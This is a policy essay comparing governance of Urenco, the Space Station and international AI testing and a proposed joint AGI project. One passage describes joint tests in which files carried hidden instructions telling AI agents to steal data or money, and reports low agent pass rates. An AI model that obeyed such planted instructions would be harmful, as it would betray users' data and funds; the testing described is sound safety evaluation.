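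Under Article VII, the governments must ensure that shareholders do not gain access to classified information merely by owning part of ETC. Areva could therefore own half the manufacturer and buy its machines without an automatic right to see how they worked. If secrets are lost, or an agency reasonably suspects an unauthorised disclosure, the national agency concerned must promptly tell the others, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent another loss. These rules might not have prevented Khan from getting in, but they would have made it harder for one country to withhold its suspicions from the others.

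The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology in the United States* (2012) sets out a further agreement, which covered any new American plants that Urenco or Areva built with ETC's technology. The New Mexico plant stayed under the 1992 treaty.

### Where the veto stops

A government cannot veto the use of rights that another government reserved at the start. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Dutch foreign minister Berendsen (2026) told parliament that Britain had kept the right to use Urenco's technology for national defence. Britain has now asked the company to help it rebuild a supply of reactor fuel for defence purposes, and Berendsen wrote that Urenco must cooperate. Article VI of the Almelo treaty forbids the company to produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but it has no general ban on fuel for military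 reactors.

The Treaty of Washington has a similar gap. Its definition of special nuclear material covers plutonium and enriched uranium but not tritium, an ingredient of American nuclear weapons that a civil power station can make while generating electricity. In the 2020 exchange, Dutch members quoted a report in *Physics Today* that Urenco's partner governments thought the treaty allowed the company to supply fuel for producing tritium.

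The private shareholders can also obstruct the governments. In 2013 the Dutch government announced that it wanted to sell its shares. By October 2016 it had agreed with Britain and Germany on a bill to protect the public interest after a sale, according to members in the Tweede Kamer exchange. It could not introduce the bill because E.ON and RWE had not accepted it. The two companies later rejected the proposed company structure in writing. The Netherlands still owns its one-third share.

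### The International Space Station's agencies

A fault in one Space Station module can endanger everyone on board, so the partners cannot leave daily operations to a company and meet only occasionally to approve exports. Fifteen governments signed the station's Intergovernmental Agreement in January 1998. It counts the eleven European states as one partner, making five partners in all. Article 4 names the cooperating agencies of four partners: NASA, the Canadian Space Agency, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Russian Space Agency, now Roscosmos. Japan named its agency in a separate memorandum with NASA.

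A cooperating agency is designated to build and operate its partner's part of the station with public money. It has no investment share to sell and no weighted vote. NASA has a memorandum with each of the other four partners, so it is the only agency that is a party to all four.

Article 7 makes consensus the goal. A NASA official chairs the senior body, the Multilateral Coordination Board. Under NASA's memorandum with ESA, the chair may decide alone if the members cannot agree in the time available. The chair cannot use this power to take away rights in the memorandum, such as ESA's right to 51 per cent of the use of its Columbus laboratory. In an emergency, NASA may take any decision necessary to protect the station or its crew.

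Disagreements go first to the agencies, and agency heads can take up whatever their staff cannot settle. Under Article 23, any partner may then ask for talks between governments, and the partner it asks must agree promptly. If those talks fail, the partners concerned may choose conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but none of these is compulsory.

NASA's power to decide is also limited because each partner keeps jurisdiction and control over the modules it registers. One example is a slow air leak, first noticed in 2019, in a tunnel of a Russian module. In November 2024 Bob Cabana, who chaired NASA's advisory committee on the station, said that the American and Russian teams disagreed about the cause and about how serious the leak might become. NASA feared a catastrophic failure, which Roscosmos thought unrealistic. As a compromise, they agreed to keep the hatch to the tunnel closed more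 often. Even if NASA had won a vote on the matter, it would still have lacked engineers who knew the module as well as Roscosmos did.

### The station after the invasion of Ukraine

The agreement has no procedure for expelling a partner, and a partner that wants to leave must give a year's notice. In July 2022 the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia would leave after 2024, but Russia did not give formal notice. In April 2023 NASA announced that Russia had committed to the station until 2028, while the other partners planned to stay until 2030.

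That same July, NASA publicly rebuked Russia after cosmonauts posed on the station with flags of Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine. NASA and Russia's space agency also signed an agreement to carry each other's crew members. An American flew on a Soyuz that September, and a Russian flew on a SpaceX capsule in October. In July 2025, the heads of the two agencies met in Florida to discuss continued operations.

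ESA ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover in 2022 but kept working with it on the space station, probably not only because of legal obligation. A sudden break there would have endangered the crew, since the American side supplied most of the electricity and Russian engines provided most of the thrust that kept the station in orbit. The dependence on Russian engines has weakened as American cargo craft have shown that they can also raise the station's orbit.

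### A veto over a company or a partnership of agencies?

The Joint Committee is better suited to decisions that a company can submit in advance, such as a sale or a new plant. It is less able to prevent an employee from copying documents or to stop a use that the treaty already allows. Its members also depend on Urenco for much of their information. Two of the three governments own shares, so they profit from sales that they are supposed to judge on security grounds. The Dutch finance minister told parliament in the Tweede Kamer exchange that shareholding was only a last safeguard, after laws and treaties. Members of the liberal VVD party wanted to keep shareholding out of export questions altogether, which is a good rule if officials can follow it.

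Space agencies have engineers who run the equipment every day, so they can notice a technical problem sooner than a committee of diplomats. But nobody outside the partnership supervises them as the Joint Committee supervises Urenco. NASA may be under pressure to keep the station working and within budget when it decides a risk is acceptable. The partners' financial obligations also depend on their legislatures approving the money. Urenco, by contrast, can pay for much of its own growth, and Urenco USA (2026) put private investment in the New Mexico plant at more than $5 billion since 2006.

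The two arrangements also expose different amounts of information. Urenco's founders pooled their designs to build a better centrifuge, and all three were exposed when one was careless. The station's partners mostly have to share what they need to connect their modules and operate them safely, and Article 19 does not require transfers that break a partner's own laws. This protects each country's rocket and spacecraft designs but makes it harder for one partner to inspect or repair another's module.

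## Who represents states in international AI testing, and could a national laboratory do it?

Technical bodies already represent their governments in international AI testing, much as space agencies do on the International Space Station. Since November 2024, ten of them have met in a network of Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They test AI models together and write guidance on how to test them, but they own no shared equipment and have had little to vote on so far.

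According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed its founding document, the Seoul Statement of Intent, and were potential members. That September, Raimondo and the secretary of state announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being.

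The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued a mission statement when its members first met, in San Francisco. It describes the members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and that suggest solutions. The statement is not a treaty, and it did not set up a governing board, a common budget or a way to outvote a member. At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images and sound that AI produces), not for running the network.

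In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The coordinator leads the drafting of guidance but cannot commit other members to it.

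Members that disagree can leave a question open. In February 2026, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, listed eight areas of agreement, such as the need to state an evaluation's purpose in advance, and five open questions, including how much evaluators should publish about dangerous capabilities. Intelsat's Board could not have left the choice of a satellite open, because somebody had to sign the contract for it.

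### Who fills each place

The members have made about as many different choices as the governments that joined Intelsat did.

| Member | Who takes part | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The centre known until autumn 2026 as CAISI | An office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Part of the science and technology ministry |
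| European Union | AI Office | Part of the European Commission |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Part of the industry ministry |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A ministry |
| France | INESIA | A joint programme of existing public bodies, with no legal personality of its own |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a public agency for information technology |
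| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute | Part of ETRI, a government-funded research institute |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | A centre at Nanyang Technological University, designated by the government |
| Kenya | A team with a government mandate | Unclear |

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the members as government bodies, but this fits only loosely because they include a university centre. France has its own place and also belongs to the European Union, which has a separate one. This double representation does no harm while the network doesn't vote, but the other members would probably object to it in a body that did.

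National laboratories already take part in several of these arrangements. South Korea's ETRI is a national laboratory by any ordinary definition, and France's programme includes the national metrology laboratory. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers from Data61, a branch of the national science agency. NIST is a federal measurement laboratory staffed by federal employees. The question for the United States is therefore whether a contractor-operated laboratory, such as one of the Energy Department's, should take over from an office in a laboratory that the government runs directly.

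### Three joint tests

The first joint test took place in October and November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone could download, on public benchmarks. The members acknowledged that the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but accepted this because the exercise was about how to run a test together.

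At first the three institutes got different results. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the American institute's. The teams exchanged code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and had extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

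The gap was larger on a reading test, where the two teams prompted the model differently. The American team gave it detailed instructions and had it reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. The British team gave it basic instructions and no worked examples, and it scored 73.3. Both scores were legitimate, but they measured the model's performance with different amounts of help. Ministers deciding whether such a model was too dangerous to release could reach opposite decisions from the same test. A country's representative therefore needs to understand how the testers got their scores.

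The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages and also tested cyber skills. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the United States contributed input and analysis to the cyber tests. Members produced 6,000 translated prompts. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), automated graders gave fairly similar results across languages, but human reviewers found errors in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi.

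The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led that on cyber attacks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests. Other members translated tasks, wrote new ones or read records of what the agents had done.

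Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explain how the tests for fraud and leaks were scored. An agent asked to do something harmful passed only if it refused outright. In other tasks the request was harmless, but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The agent then had to ignore the hidden instructions without refusing the harmless request.

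UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents did badly, with a best pass rate in any language of about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. A few combinations of model and risk reached 60 to 70 per cent, whereas the highest rates in the earlier, conversational tests were about 99 per cent. The models and tasks had changed between the exercises, so this is at most a hint that agents are less safe than chatbots. The AI systems used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 23 and 28 per cent of cases, which is too often for them to replace human reviewers. In the cyber tests, faults in the test machines affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed.

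The United States was not among the participants that UK AISI named. The results came out in July 2025, about a month after the Commerce Department changed the mission of its AI institute. But a test this size must have started well before that, so the timing is weak evidence that the change caused the absence. The other institutes could still test agents without the Americans, whereas Intelsat could hardly have bought a satellite in the 1960s without Comsat.

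The network's first joint guidance, in July 2026, was narrower than this research. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers automatically graded tests and assumes evaluators will use existing tests. It does not cover agents, efforts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says later guidance will give agents particular attention.

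A place in the network also does not give a country access to unreleased models, which each institute has to arrange with the companies. In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers could see what the models could do. A company may be willing to give such a version to its own government but not to nine other governments.

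### A representative the government can rename

A government needs little procedure to change its representative's role when that representative is part of a department, as the American institute's recent history shows. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave it several new tasks, including representing American interests abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

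Lutnick's direction to CAISI was an instruction, and a broader one than Comsat usually received. Comsat's instructions dealt with particular agenda items, and three agencies had to agree on them. Lutnick could give CAISI a general direction because its staff already worked for him. NIST confirmed in February 2026 that CAISI took part in the network in line with that direction and would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

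The interventions became more frequent in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the head of NIST then became acting director.

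In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director.

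The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought a closer link to the President might bring the centre more money and prominence. Its budget is only $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the British institute's according to the Associated Press, or closer to a sixth according to Transformer.

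Both views may be right, because a representative and a tester need different things. A representative is more useful to other governments when it speaks for the people who will decide, but Transformer describes the centre as peripheral to the government's decisions in 2026 to restrict exports of two Anthropic models and to delay a model from OpenAI. A tester is more useful when other governments believe its results, and they have less reason to believe results that the President's staff can withhold.

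Congress could make the centre more secure by establishing it in law. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, that would do this with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. A statute would make it harder for a secretary to change the centre's purpose by press release, but the events of April and June could happen again unless the statute also protected the director's job and the right to publish.

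### Who speaks to China?

China does not belong to the network. The United States deals with China through a separate dialogue, which the two governments agreed on in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most prominent American voice so far. In a speech on 10 November, he said that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Presidents Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week.

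Bessent's role probably comes from the trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, names the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as Bessent's counterpart in those talks. It is still unclear who will lead each side once the dialogue becomes routine. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, would also have a claim to lead the American side, since he heads the President's new Super Intelligence Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* names a senior defence official and the heads of two other agencies among the force's members, but nobody from the testing centre.

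This is the kind of delegation that negotiated the Intelsat treaty. It can make commitments for the government, which the testing centre can't do alone. But a discussion of how to test models will quickly turn to questions like the ones that divided the British and American teams in 2024, and a finance minister will need testers there to answer them.

### What the Energy Department's laboratories do

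The American nuclear weapons laboratories have knowledge that AI companies cannot legally obtain. If a company's model explains how to design a warhead, only someone with access to secret designs can tell whether the explanation is dangerous or simply wrong, and most of the company's staff lack that access.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency and the department's laboratories on a filter to separate worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. Anthropic said the filter was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, agreed with OpenAI in 2024 to study whether a model could help people do laboratory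 work in biology.

The laboratories also contribute to the government's general testing. The Energy Department and ten of its laboratories joined the TRAINS Taskforce when the Commerce Department formed it in November 2024. CAISI convenes the taskforce, through which experts from several agencies comment on evaluations. CAISI's agreements with companies also allow testing in classified environments. The laboratories therefore already do sensitive work for CAISI, the American representative in the network, without holding that seat themselves. Oak Ridge has a similar position at ITER, where it supplies equipment while officials vote.

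### The case for giving a laboratory the seat

The network, or a successor, could become a standing test body with a board that votes on which models to test and how. Supporters of a national laboratory could then argue that it has the expertise, the secure buildings and more distance from AI companies than an office that serves as their main contact in government.

The Energy Department's laboratories have expertise beyond nuclear physics. They run some of the world's fastest computers and employ specialists in biology and cyber security. But they know most about the subjects a dangerous answer might cover, while the disagreements in the joint tests came from prompts, answer lengths and grading. These are problems of measurement, where NIST has at least as good a claim to expertise. Transformer credits the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. A laboratory might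 also be strong in only one of the fields a board would cover, and would then depend on its rivals' advice for most votes.

Secure buildings would help, because a body that held an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards removed, would need to protect it from theft at least as carefully as Urenco protects its centrifuges. That is a reason to run the test at a laboratory, but the laboratory can host it without having a vote. Security also makes it harder to work with foreign partners. American law allows the government to share nuclear weapons secrets only with countries that have a special agreement, such as Britain. Representatives of Kenya or Singapore might have to accept a one-line result from questions they were not allowed to read. They would have good reason to be uneasy about that, because in the pilot three teams found their mistakes by reading one another's code and logs.

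The claim that the laboratories are more distant from the companies is weaker than it first looks. CAISI's mission did make it industry's "primary point of contact", and a tester that needs a company's goodwill to get its next model may be tempted to write a lenient report. But the laboratories also work with these companies, so a laboratory could end up judging a model that its own scientists rely on. In January 2025, OpenAI arranged to put one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer. That December, the Energy Department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for a programme to use AI in research.

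A laboratory also has its own interests. More testing would bring it money, staff and computers, so it would tend to favour large tests at its own site. The contractor that runs it wants the department to renew its contract, so the contractor is unlikely to oppose the department openly. A laboratory with these interests can still give advice, but a government should know about them before letting it vote.

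A better argument for a laboratory, which the usual list leaves out, is that its staff would have some independence from the government. The White House removed Burns in four days, and it might have found that harder if he had worked for a contractor. Other governments might also trust the results more if scientists outside the civil service produced them. The protection would be limited, because the Energy Department approves the laboratory's work, pays for it and can classify the findings. It would still be useful, provided the contract gave the laboratory a right to publish whatever was not secret.

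This argument supports giving the laboratory independence over its results. A country's representative, however, should have little independence from the government, because the other members want to know that its vote reflects the government's position. A contractor has no authority to bind the state, so it would have to wait for officials to decide any important question. South Korea's use of a research institute is not evidence against this, because the network has not yet asked its members to commit their governments to anything.

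I think it would be better for an official to cast the vote and a laboratory to run the sensitive tests, with all members receiving the results at the same time as the laboratory's own government. Sharing results simultaneously would be hard for nuclear questions but could work for many others.

Some of these worries apply to evaluators everywhere, whoever holds a country's seat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. That could give a testing body independent testers, but governments would still have to decide who votes.

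### An invented vote

In a hypothetical case, the standing body exists and has ten members with one vote each. Livermore, a contractor-operated weapons laboratory in California, holds the American seat. An American company has a new model, and the board will vote on a joint test of the model's skill at cyber attacks and knowledge of nuclear weapons. The government instructs Livermore through the four-week procedure it once used for Comsat. The State Department still sends the instruction, but the Energy and Commerce departments replace the other two agencies.

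| Day | What happens | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Livermore sends the agenda to the three departments | The company plans to release the model in three weeks |
| 4 | Commerce flags the item, and State tells Livermore to take no action on it | Foreign institutes go on designing the test without the Americans |
| 10 | The departments ask for documents | Commerce has the company's testing agreement, so Livermore knows little about the model |
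| 15 | The company replaces the model with a newer version that uses more tools | The departments are studying a model that nobody will release |
| 22 | The company releases the new version | The board can no longer test it before release |
| 27 | Energy supports the test and Commerce opposes it, and State sends "no objection" if the nuclear questions stay at Livermore | The members will not see how Livermore tested for the gravest risk |
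| 29 | Livermore votes in favour, and the motion passes by seven votes to three | The company has not agreed to give foreign institutes the version without safeguards |

The delay is the most obvious failure and the easiest to fix. Officials could give Livermore a standing instruction to vote for any test that met certain conditions, such as that the company had consented and that secret questions stayed in the country. Officials would then need to act only on exceptions, perhaps within two days. But they would have to write conditions that still made sense for the next model, and they would probably ask Livermore to draft them. Livermore would then have much the same advantage that Comsat had, since it would know more than the officials instructing it and would gain from a bigger programme of tests.

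A faster procedure would not settle the dispute between Commerce and Energy either. The agencies in 1966 did not make clear who should prevail, and the State Department's "no objection" again leaves the question open here. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force might settle it quickly, but each test would then probably become a White House decision.

The last row of the table would be the hardest to change. No American law obliges an AI company to give its model to the centre, let alone to a foreign institute. When Intelsat's Board voted for a satellite, its members had the money to buy it. A majority of this board could authorise a test, but the model would belong to a company with no seat on the board, which could not obtain it until governments required access or companies promised it in advance.

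## Who would hold a country's seat in a joint AI training project?

A project that trained its own AI models would not need a company's permission to test them. Its board would decide how a model should behave, who could use it and whether to release its weights. No group of governments has set up a project on this scale. Forethought made a historical case for one in its 2025 report on Intelsat and proposed a design in January 2026.

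### Why copy Intelsat?

The United States could have built the first satellite system alone. It had a large technical lead, investors wanted more Comsat shares than the company had to sell, and Comsat had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the other countries signed any agreement. According to Forethought, foreign governments did not substantially pressure the United States to share. The Americans wanted partners because imposing a system on everyone else would have been poor propaganda, and because the system needed ground stations in other countries, which those countries had to build or let Americans build.

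Forethought thinks a joint AI project could benefit the United States and its allies even more. The United States would have better access to allied researchers and equipment, while its allies would get advanced models and some influence over them. The project could also change which kinds of AI people build, much as Washington used Intelsat to get synchronous satellites instead of AT&T's system. The project could pay for useful applications and ban dangerous ones.

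Intelsat is only one success, so it is a poor guide to how often such bodies fail. Forethought also lists four important differences between satellites and AGI, each of which would change what a country needs from its representative.

| Difference | Likely effect on an agreement | What the representative would need |
|---|---|---|
| AGI could be worth far more | Countries may accept a small share, and outsiders have a stronger claim to benefits | Much more capital |
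| It has more military uses | Members will be warier of sharing, so there may have to be fewer of them | Security clearances and guarded sites |
| Governments have been less involved so far | They must quickly hire people who understand the technology | Expertise that is mostly in private companies |
| The United States depends more on its allies | Allies can get better terms, but talks may take longer | Authority to bargain over chips and equipment |

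Military use may be the hardest difference to manage. Armed forces had their own satellites for secret traffic, so Intelsat's members could share a commercial system without sharing a military one. Even then, American arms-export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. An AGI that could plan a company's deliveries could probably plan an army's too, so members could not separate the two uses just by building a second system.

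### The design of January 2026

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a working note, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. It defines AGI more strictly than the earlier report does, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

Nine countries would found the project, which has the working name Intelsat for AGI. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan is too, but it would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join.

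Members would agree not to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model without the project's approval. A country outside the project would be in good standing if it kept to the same limit and did not attack members. In return, it would get restricted access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

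The project would contract the training to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. That should give the project a long enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments, which is one of the main reasons for having a single project.

The United States would own 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale in stages to countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would get votes.

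Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. In the main text of the note, major decisions, including the AI's basic aims, its deployment and the release of its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A draft treaty in the appendix adds other major decisions, such as the choice of contractor and amendments to the treaty. But under the draft, major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes, not the founders' agreement.

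### Two-thirds of which votes?

The omission matters because the American share of the votes depends on who else can vote. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent, that equity probably isn't counted in the vote total. The same should be true of unsold equity.

| Who holds the 23 per cent? | Do countries in good standing vote? | American share of votes | All founders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 67.0% |
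| Countries | No | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 77.6% | 100% |

In the first row, the founders together have a third of a percentage point more than two-thirds of the votes. They could carry any major decision against the rest of the world, but only if they all agreed. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares and one refused, the others would have 65.1 per cent and would need votes from outside the group.

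In the last two rows, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself. Under the main text, it would still need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block it. New Zealand's vote would count as much as Japan's. Under the draft treaty, the United States could make every major decision alone, including whether to amend the treaty.

Those rows also describe the project's first months, because the 23 per cent goes on sale in stages. If countries in good standing vote, the United States keeps two-thirds of the votes until other countries have bought more than 1 of the 23 percentage points. If they don't, it keeps two-thirds until other countries have bought more than 11 points. By then the board might already have chosen a contractor and decided what the AI should value.

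Countries in good standing probably would not vote, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit that members get on top of what those countries receive. Few of them could expect a board seat anyway, since that requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. India has a little under a fifth of the world's population, so it would get about 0.9 per cent if every country were in good standing.

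A 1964 rule required Comsat to get 12.5 votes besides its own on listed matters. The same rule would solve much of this problem. If the United States held 67.5 per cent of the votes, a major decision would need 80 per cent, so some allies would always have to agree.

### Locks and switches

The founders would also have physical means of restraining the United States. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine founders. Cryptographers already have methods for this, such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, in which a set number of parts recovers the secret and any smaller number reveals nothing.

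This would protect weights in storage. But a model generally has to be unlocked to run, so once the founders had approved its use, working copies would exist in data centres, half of them in the United States. The founders would therefore also have switches to shut down the data centres.

Forethought does not specify how many founders would be needed to use the switches. If one were enough, any founder could stop the project during an unrelated quarrel. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), which mostly argues for a different kind of project, describes a way to avoid this, in which several countries would each hold a key and the data centres would run only while enough of them kept sending signed messages.

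The United States might well refuse any such switch. A footnote in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum copy of the same note, concedes this and suggests a milder version. Each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy those chips if others broke the agreement. That would slow an American takeover but not prevent it, since the Americans would still have their own chips.

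### Who would sit on the board?

Forethought's proposal gives board seats to "representatives" of countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, but neither the main text nor the draft treaty specifies who appoints or instructs them. Companies that buy equity cannot sit on the board. A country might still be able to appoint a company to represent it, as the United States appointed Comsat, but the treaty would have to make that clear.

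The draft has no operating agreement either. States would hold the equity themselves, so a government could not leave the debt to a company as it could in Inmarsat. Someone in each founding country would also have to hold that country's part of the weights and its shutdown switch. Forethought gives the switches to each founder's "leadership", which could mean a president, a minister or an agency. A country could assign voting, payment, and custody of the weights and switch to different organisations.

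### What laboratories already do together

National laboratories cooperate across borders on AI, but under much looser arrangements. The main American programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department has led since November 2025 and which uses AI to speed up research. Jamison (2026) reports in *The Genesis Mission* that the programme brings together all seventeen of the department's laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists. Oak Ridge is adding two computers for it, and the nuclear security agency is in charge of classified AI.

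Japan became its first foreign partner in June 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), the two countries each plan to spend $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams from twelve American laboratories and twelve Japanese institutions will work on subjects such as fusion, new materials and automated laboratories. The teams will have access to the department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku.

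The US Department of Energy and two Japanese ministries signed a statement of intent to work together on the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts*. The laboratories do the research. The statement gives each country's researchers the same permissions as the other country's researchers, but officials were still discussing how to share important data. The money depends on future appropriations, so Japan would probably have no legal claim if Congress refused to provide it. The department expected to announce more partners later in the year, all of them strong American allies.

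The Genesis Mission Consortium has roughly seventy members, including companies and universities, and is not a body of states. TechWerx, an intermediary run by the research institute RTI International, administers it for the Department of Energy. The Trillion Parameter Consortium is also a voluntary collaboration without a treaty. Laboratories, universities and companies formed it in 2023 to work on large AI models for science.

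Europe's EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers and allocates time on them, is closer to a treaty body. It has legal personality and a governing board on which the European Commission and the participating states vote. National centres, such as the one in Barcelona, host the machines. But European Union law created EuroHPC, so a group that included the United States and Japan would have to negotiate its own legal basis.

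To become a body like Intelsat, the partnership with Japan would need at least a binding founding agreement, a board, a rule for dividing votes and an owner for any models the teams trained. Its research topics are also far from building AGI. So far, the laboratories have experience of working together, which would help them run shared computers but wouldn't help much in deciding when to switch them off.

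### A department, a laboratory or a company?

The United States could give its seat to a department such as Energy, one of that department's laboratories, or a new company chartered by Congress.

| | Department | National laboratory | Chartered company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Moderate, with help from its laboratories | Strong in computing and science, weaker in training the largest models | Could hire from AI companies |
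| Capital | Whatever Congress votes | Whatever the department passes on | Could sell shares |
| Secrecy | Strong | Strong | Would have to build it |
| Obedience | Direct | Through the operator's contract | Needs a statute |
| Conflict of interest | Depends on AI companies for help | Would gain from hosting the project | Loses money if the project pauses |

Because the project would contract out the training, the representative would need only enough expertise to judge the contractor's work and the test results, not to train the model. A laboratory could take on this role sooner than a new company, though the company could pay higher salaries and might eventually have better staff.

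The best argument for giving the seat to a company is that it could raise capital. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The American share would be $520 billion, or about $578 billion if countries in good standing received their 10 per cent free. By comparison, Comsat's share sale in 1964 raised about $2 billion in today's money.

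The Energy Department's AI funding is far smaller than these sums. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft allowed about $468 million for the Genesis Mission, less than a thousandth of the American share of a trillion-dollar run. Congress might provide far more if it believed AGI was close, but a laboratory would still have to wait for the department to fund it, and the department would have to wait for Congress to approve the money.

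A government department and its laboratories would have a clear advantage in guarding the model's weights, but they might find it hard to separate the shared project from their own secret work. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) lists designing weapons components faster among the mission's new aims, and the Defense Department planned to contribute more than $1.3 billion in the next fiscal year. Foreign members would want to know whether the shared model was being used for weapons work. Bostrom points out that a listed company, by contrast, could reveal sensitive information to competitors through the disclosures it owes investors.

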